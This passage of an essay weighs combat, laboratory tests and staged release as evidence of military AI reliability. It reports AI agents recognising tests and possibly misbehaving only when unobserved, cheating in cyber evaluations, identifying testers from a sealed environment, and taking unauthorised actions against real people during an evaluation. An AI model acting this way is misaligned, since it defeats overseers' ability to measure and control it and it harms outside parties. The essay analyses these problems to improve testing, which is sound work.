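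Kane and Chaudhry support their concern with HalluLens, a test on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That range shouldn't be read as Maven's error rate, because the test dates from 2025 and answering from memory is a different task from summarising supplied documents. But such a wide range shows why a single reliability figure for "AI" would be of little use to a commander.

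The memorandum asks for data on how fast offices deploy models, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Speed and use can both rise while accuracy falls, so only the data on missions could reveal a problem, and that depends on somebody establishing what each strike hit.

### Twelve runs on one network

In laboratory evaluation, testers set a task whose correct result they know, and count every attempt. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether models could break into a well-protected target without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no planted way in, and that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

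EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault stopping its twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. If the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 imply a success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Few combat records include how many times each model tried and what happened to a run that stopped early. Both models faced the same network, so an easier mission or a better crew can't explain the difference. The result also shows that test results for an earlier model can be badly out of date, which gives some support to the Pentagon's argument and just as much to the case for new tests.

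The test conditions limit what the score means. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result doesn't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has said that its earlier ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. All 12 runs also used one network, so, like drone flights into the same jammer, they provide less information than runs on 12 different networks would.

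Other laboratory tests are closer to military work. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests models on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and reports critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on tactical decisions and finds that their decisions are much worse when information is degraded or when the models are compressed to run on small computers. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) finds that models often mark civilians as targets in drone images, but it does not measure targeting accuracy or performance in real military workflows.

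Laboratories can also vary one condition at a time. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches and a moving one on 47 percent. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, the rate fell to 8 percent. The average across all nine settings and 540 launches was 20 percent, but it depends on which settings Anthropic chose to include. Anthropic concedes that nothing replaces tests with real hardware for software that has to work on a battlefield.

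### When a model can tell that it is a test

Unlike a drone's tracking software, a language model may be able to detect whether it is being tested or used in the field, and could then behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own over many steps) had identified the institute by name from inside a sealed test environment, despite measures to prevent this, and had inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

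Testers can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, it would take only 100 for real tasks, so testers could expect to see about one case of misbehaviour and would estimate a rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true one. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the estimate. An enemy who saves a countermeasure for later creates much the same problem, because the system's record up to that point does not show how it performs against the countermeasure.

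Models can also pass a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that found the answer in a file the testers left behind, for instance, would get full marks for a skill it might not have. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but that takes far longer than reading its score.

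In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures involving cyber capabilities in their own evaluation programmes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats these failures as symptoms of a wider problem: testing of frontier models is still largely improvised and has little basis in engineering standards.

Laboratory tests can do harm outside the laboratory. During what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an analysis of why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack. This is far less serious than a missile hitting the wrong building, but it means that a simulation's safety depends on how well it is contained.

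### Release in stages

Companies that make frontier models also learn from ordinary use. In staged deployment, a company releases a model to a limited group, watches what happens, and fixes problems before giving more people access. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has approved.

Developers often use laboratory results to decide how cautious the first step of a release should be. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets after receiving only a general goal. When early tests could not rule this out for its upcoming Astra model, the company increased its testing of safeguards before release. It did so without proof that the model was dangerous, which is roughly the reverse of a rule that fields every new model within a month.

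After release, companies search their logs for misuse. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development. It used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. All but one of the misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes.

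This could mean that the safeguards on the powerful models work, but it could also mean that fewer people had access to them, that they had been available for less time, or that whoever misused them was better at hiding it. Neither a list of detected cases nor a list of confirmed drone strikes includes the total number of attempts, so neither is enough to calculate a rate.

Like combat claims, these records have the further weakness of being self-reported. A company decides which incidents to publish and how to describe them. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledges a case of AI exploiting Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and says Astra was not involved. Readers have to trust the company about which model was responsible and whether similar cases remain unpublished.

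Early users are also a selected group. If only security firms can use a model, we can learn little from their experience about how it will treat a lonely teenager. Success rates from a company's own staff are hard to interpret too, because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. Suppose agents completed a quarter of those tasks in spring and half in autumn. The agents may have improved, or staff may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Staff may also have grown bolder and handed over harder work, in which case the increase would understate the agents' improvement.

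Even so, these records have large advantages over most combat records. The company's servers can log every request, including those that achieve nothing, so the company can know the total even if the public never does. Engineers can give the same request to the same version of the model a hundred times and count the failures. If a release goes badly, they can switch everyone back to the previous version. An army can also go back to older software, but that doesn't undo a strike that has already happened.

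Staged release can reveal rare failures because it involves many more uses than a laboratory test. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a release stage with 100,000 uses should produce around ten examples. Somebody still has to recognise them, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when a user receives bad advice that sounds sensible.

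### The three compared

The next table describes the usual case for each kind of evidence. A well-kept combat log or a careless laboratory would be an exception.

| | Combat use | Laboratory evaluation | Staged deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, for that war | Limited to what testers build | High, for the users admitted so far |
| Known denominator | Rarely | Yes | Yes for the company, seldom for the public |
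| Ground truth | Often missing or disputed | Set by the testers | Good for code that runs or fails, poor for advice |
| Active adversary | Yes | Only if testers supply one | Some users attack or misuse the model |
| Stability | Enemy, crews and software all change | Testers can repeat the task, though models may recognise it | Users change, but each version is on record |
| Outside access | Very limited, because of secrecy | Good when a body like AISI runs the test | Depends on what the company shares |
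| Cost of failure | Deaths that nobody can reverse | Usually low | From a nuisance to serious harm |

Which rows matter most depends on the claim. To learn whether a guidance module survives jamming, a buyer needs an adversary and can accept a poor denominator (the count of total uses) for a while. An adversary matters little when the question is whether a language model notices outdated records, but the buyer needs ground truth about which records are outdated. Combat is therefore the obvious source of evidence about resistance to jamming and a very poor source of evidence about noticing outdated records.

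### Agents in command and control

When people rely on any of these three kinds of evidence, they assume that the system they tested is the one they will later use. That assumption is becoming less safe as armies move from models that answer questions to agents. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

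Richard and colleagues ask whether current methods could fulfil such a promise. They extracted 240 practices for testing and evaluating military AI from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and all eight hold less well for agents.

Three of the assumptions are that testers can, in advance, divide the system's possible behaviour into manageable categories, specify its inputs, and list the other systems it connects to. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group violates the second assumption if it chooses which radars and allied reports to consult. If it stops consulting a sensor whose data conflict with its picture of the ships' positions, that picture will look more consistent but may be less accurate.

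Testers also make three assumptions about stability: the system behaves in a repeatable way, old evidence remains current, and the system's objectives don't shift. But an agent with a lasting memory can change from one week to the next without any software update. Suppose it records on Monday that a coastal radar is out of action, and the enemy repairs the radar on Wednesday. The officers on watch on Friday inherit the outdated note. A tester who starts each trial with a fresh copy of the agent would never see this error.

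The last two assumptions are that evidence about separate parts still holds when engineers combine them and that a human operator can supervise the combined system. When one agent passes work to others in ordinary prose, the combined plan can be wrong even if each agent does its own job properly. One agent might plan a supply route over a bridge that another has proposed to destroy.

Richard and colleagues say the damage is to the assurance case's argument, the step that connects evidence to a claim. The tests may be sound and the claim clear, but they no longer show how the fielded system will behave. An office could therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to trust the system.

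Their answer is to make narrower claims. Current methods cannot support the claim that "the agent gives commanders sound options." They might support a claim that the agent locates ships to within two kilometres in 95 percent of runs, in one sea area, with a fixed list of sensors and a memory that staff clear every week. Testers would have to judge the whole chain of steps, because an agent can reach a correct position by faulty reasoning that fails the next day. They would also need to repeat each case. If an agent recommends one plan 85 percent of the time and a worse one 15 percent of the time, a single trial will probably show only the better plan.

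Another promising kind of claim concerns fixed limits that separate software enforces while the agent runs. For example, the software could block any target nomination whose latest image is more than 30 days old. Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than the agent's judgment, though the rule would still fail if someone entered the wrong image date.

Some evidence can only come from service, such as whether an agent's goals drift over months of real work. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding a system as a decision that officials must keep renewing, with monitoring, new measurements, dates or events on which old evidence expires, and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. This is closer to staged deployment than to a one-off approval.

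The study acknowledges several limits. It covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already do better. Its conclusions about agents come from reasoning about their properties rather than from experiments, and the dozen experts interviewed came from the researchers' personal contacts. It also leaves the assumption about human supervision for later work. The Pentagon relies on that assumption most, since its policy, according to Defense One, still requires people to select all targets.

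### Filling each other's gaps

Combat can provide better test cases for laboratories. Once investigators have established what a target really was, testers can run the stored inputs through every new model to see whether it repeats the original mistake. With 1,000 such cases, a first check could take hours, which would make a 30-day deadline much less worrying. The cases would come mostly from places investigators could reach, so a good score would be weak evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

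Famous cases also quickly become less useful as tests. A model whose training data include news reports about Minab may identify the building as a school without using the image. Anthropic checked for a similar problem when it asked models to locate people from old public posts. It also gave the models some users' pseudonyms alone. The models did no better than always guessing New York, so they had evidently not memorised the answers. A military tester could similarly give a model only a site's name and check whether it can already say what the site is.

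Laboratory tests can find failures before they kill anyone, and can measure the effect of each condition separately. They are worst at imitating a clever opponent. Testers can play the enemy by planting false reports for a model to find, but they will mostly use tricks they already know. Attackers on the public internet provide some of the missing evidence, because they constantly try to fool the same underlying models. But their aims differ from those of an army, which might spend a year on one deception.

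Staged release is hard to apply in war because it relies on starting small, which isn't always possible. The campaign against Iran averaged about 340 strikes a day, but the first day had about 1,000 targets, so the heaviest use came when staff had the least experience using the system in a war of that size. An army that wants a small first stage has to create one in peacetime.

Staff can test a model's target lists without a war. Every month, they could draw a random sample of 500 entries, have people check each one against recent images and public records, and compare their findings with the model's. They could start by hiding the model's output from planners, then let one command use it for low-risk work, and widen its use only if the error rate stays below a limit agreed beforehand. These tests would not show how staff behave under fire or what the enemy does to mislead them, but combat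 can.

### May lethal use serve as a test?

The January memorandum says the Pentagon will "measure success through continuous field experimentation", with feedback within days. Few people would object to this for software that drafts supply requests. But if the software helps select what to bomb, an error can harm residents who never agreed to take part and may gain nothing from the result. A medical researcher has to ask patients for consent and stop a trial that is hurting them, but nobody can ask people living near a target for their consent.

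There is also a serious case for deploying a system before its reliability is certain. Some of any weapon's faults will appear only when it is first used in war. An army that waits for certainty will go on using older methods, which also kill civilians. If there is good evidence that a new system makes fewer mistakes, withholding it harms people too, although nobody will be able to identify them. A country fighting an invasion, as Ukraine is, also has much less time to wait than one that chose when to start its war.

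If a strike would be lawful and justified even if nobody learned anything from it, recording the result harms no one further, and failing to record it wastes information that could save lives. Learning from combat is harder to justify when the wish to learn influences the decisions themselves, for example when commanders field a system earlier than the evidence warrants because they expect combat to reveal its faults. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce this distinction. An army that expects useful data, or a company that wants to call its product combat-proven, has a motive to judge the existing evidence generously.

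Human approval doesn't remove the problem. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, says in Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety* that having people decide the final target list is the kind of supervision he wants to require, but that how much they examine each target is "a separate question". If they examine very little, targets the software chose by mistake are still struck.

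Combat is also poorly suited to measuring rare errors because it takes so many strikes. Showing that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 strikes takes about 3,000 strikes without an error. If the true rate is one in 100, an army that completed all 3,000 would hit about 30 wrong targets. It would presumably stop sooner if it noticed the errors. But if it took a week to establish what each strike hit, an army striking at the average pace of the Iran campaign would carry out about 2,400 more strikes, 24 of them on wrong targets, before it learned the result of the first.

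So an army should have enough evidence to justify a lethal use of an AI system before it happens. It should not rely on lethal use to answer questions that an archive, a test range or a trial with hidden recommendations could answer.
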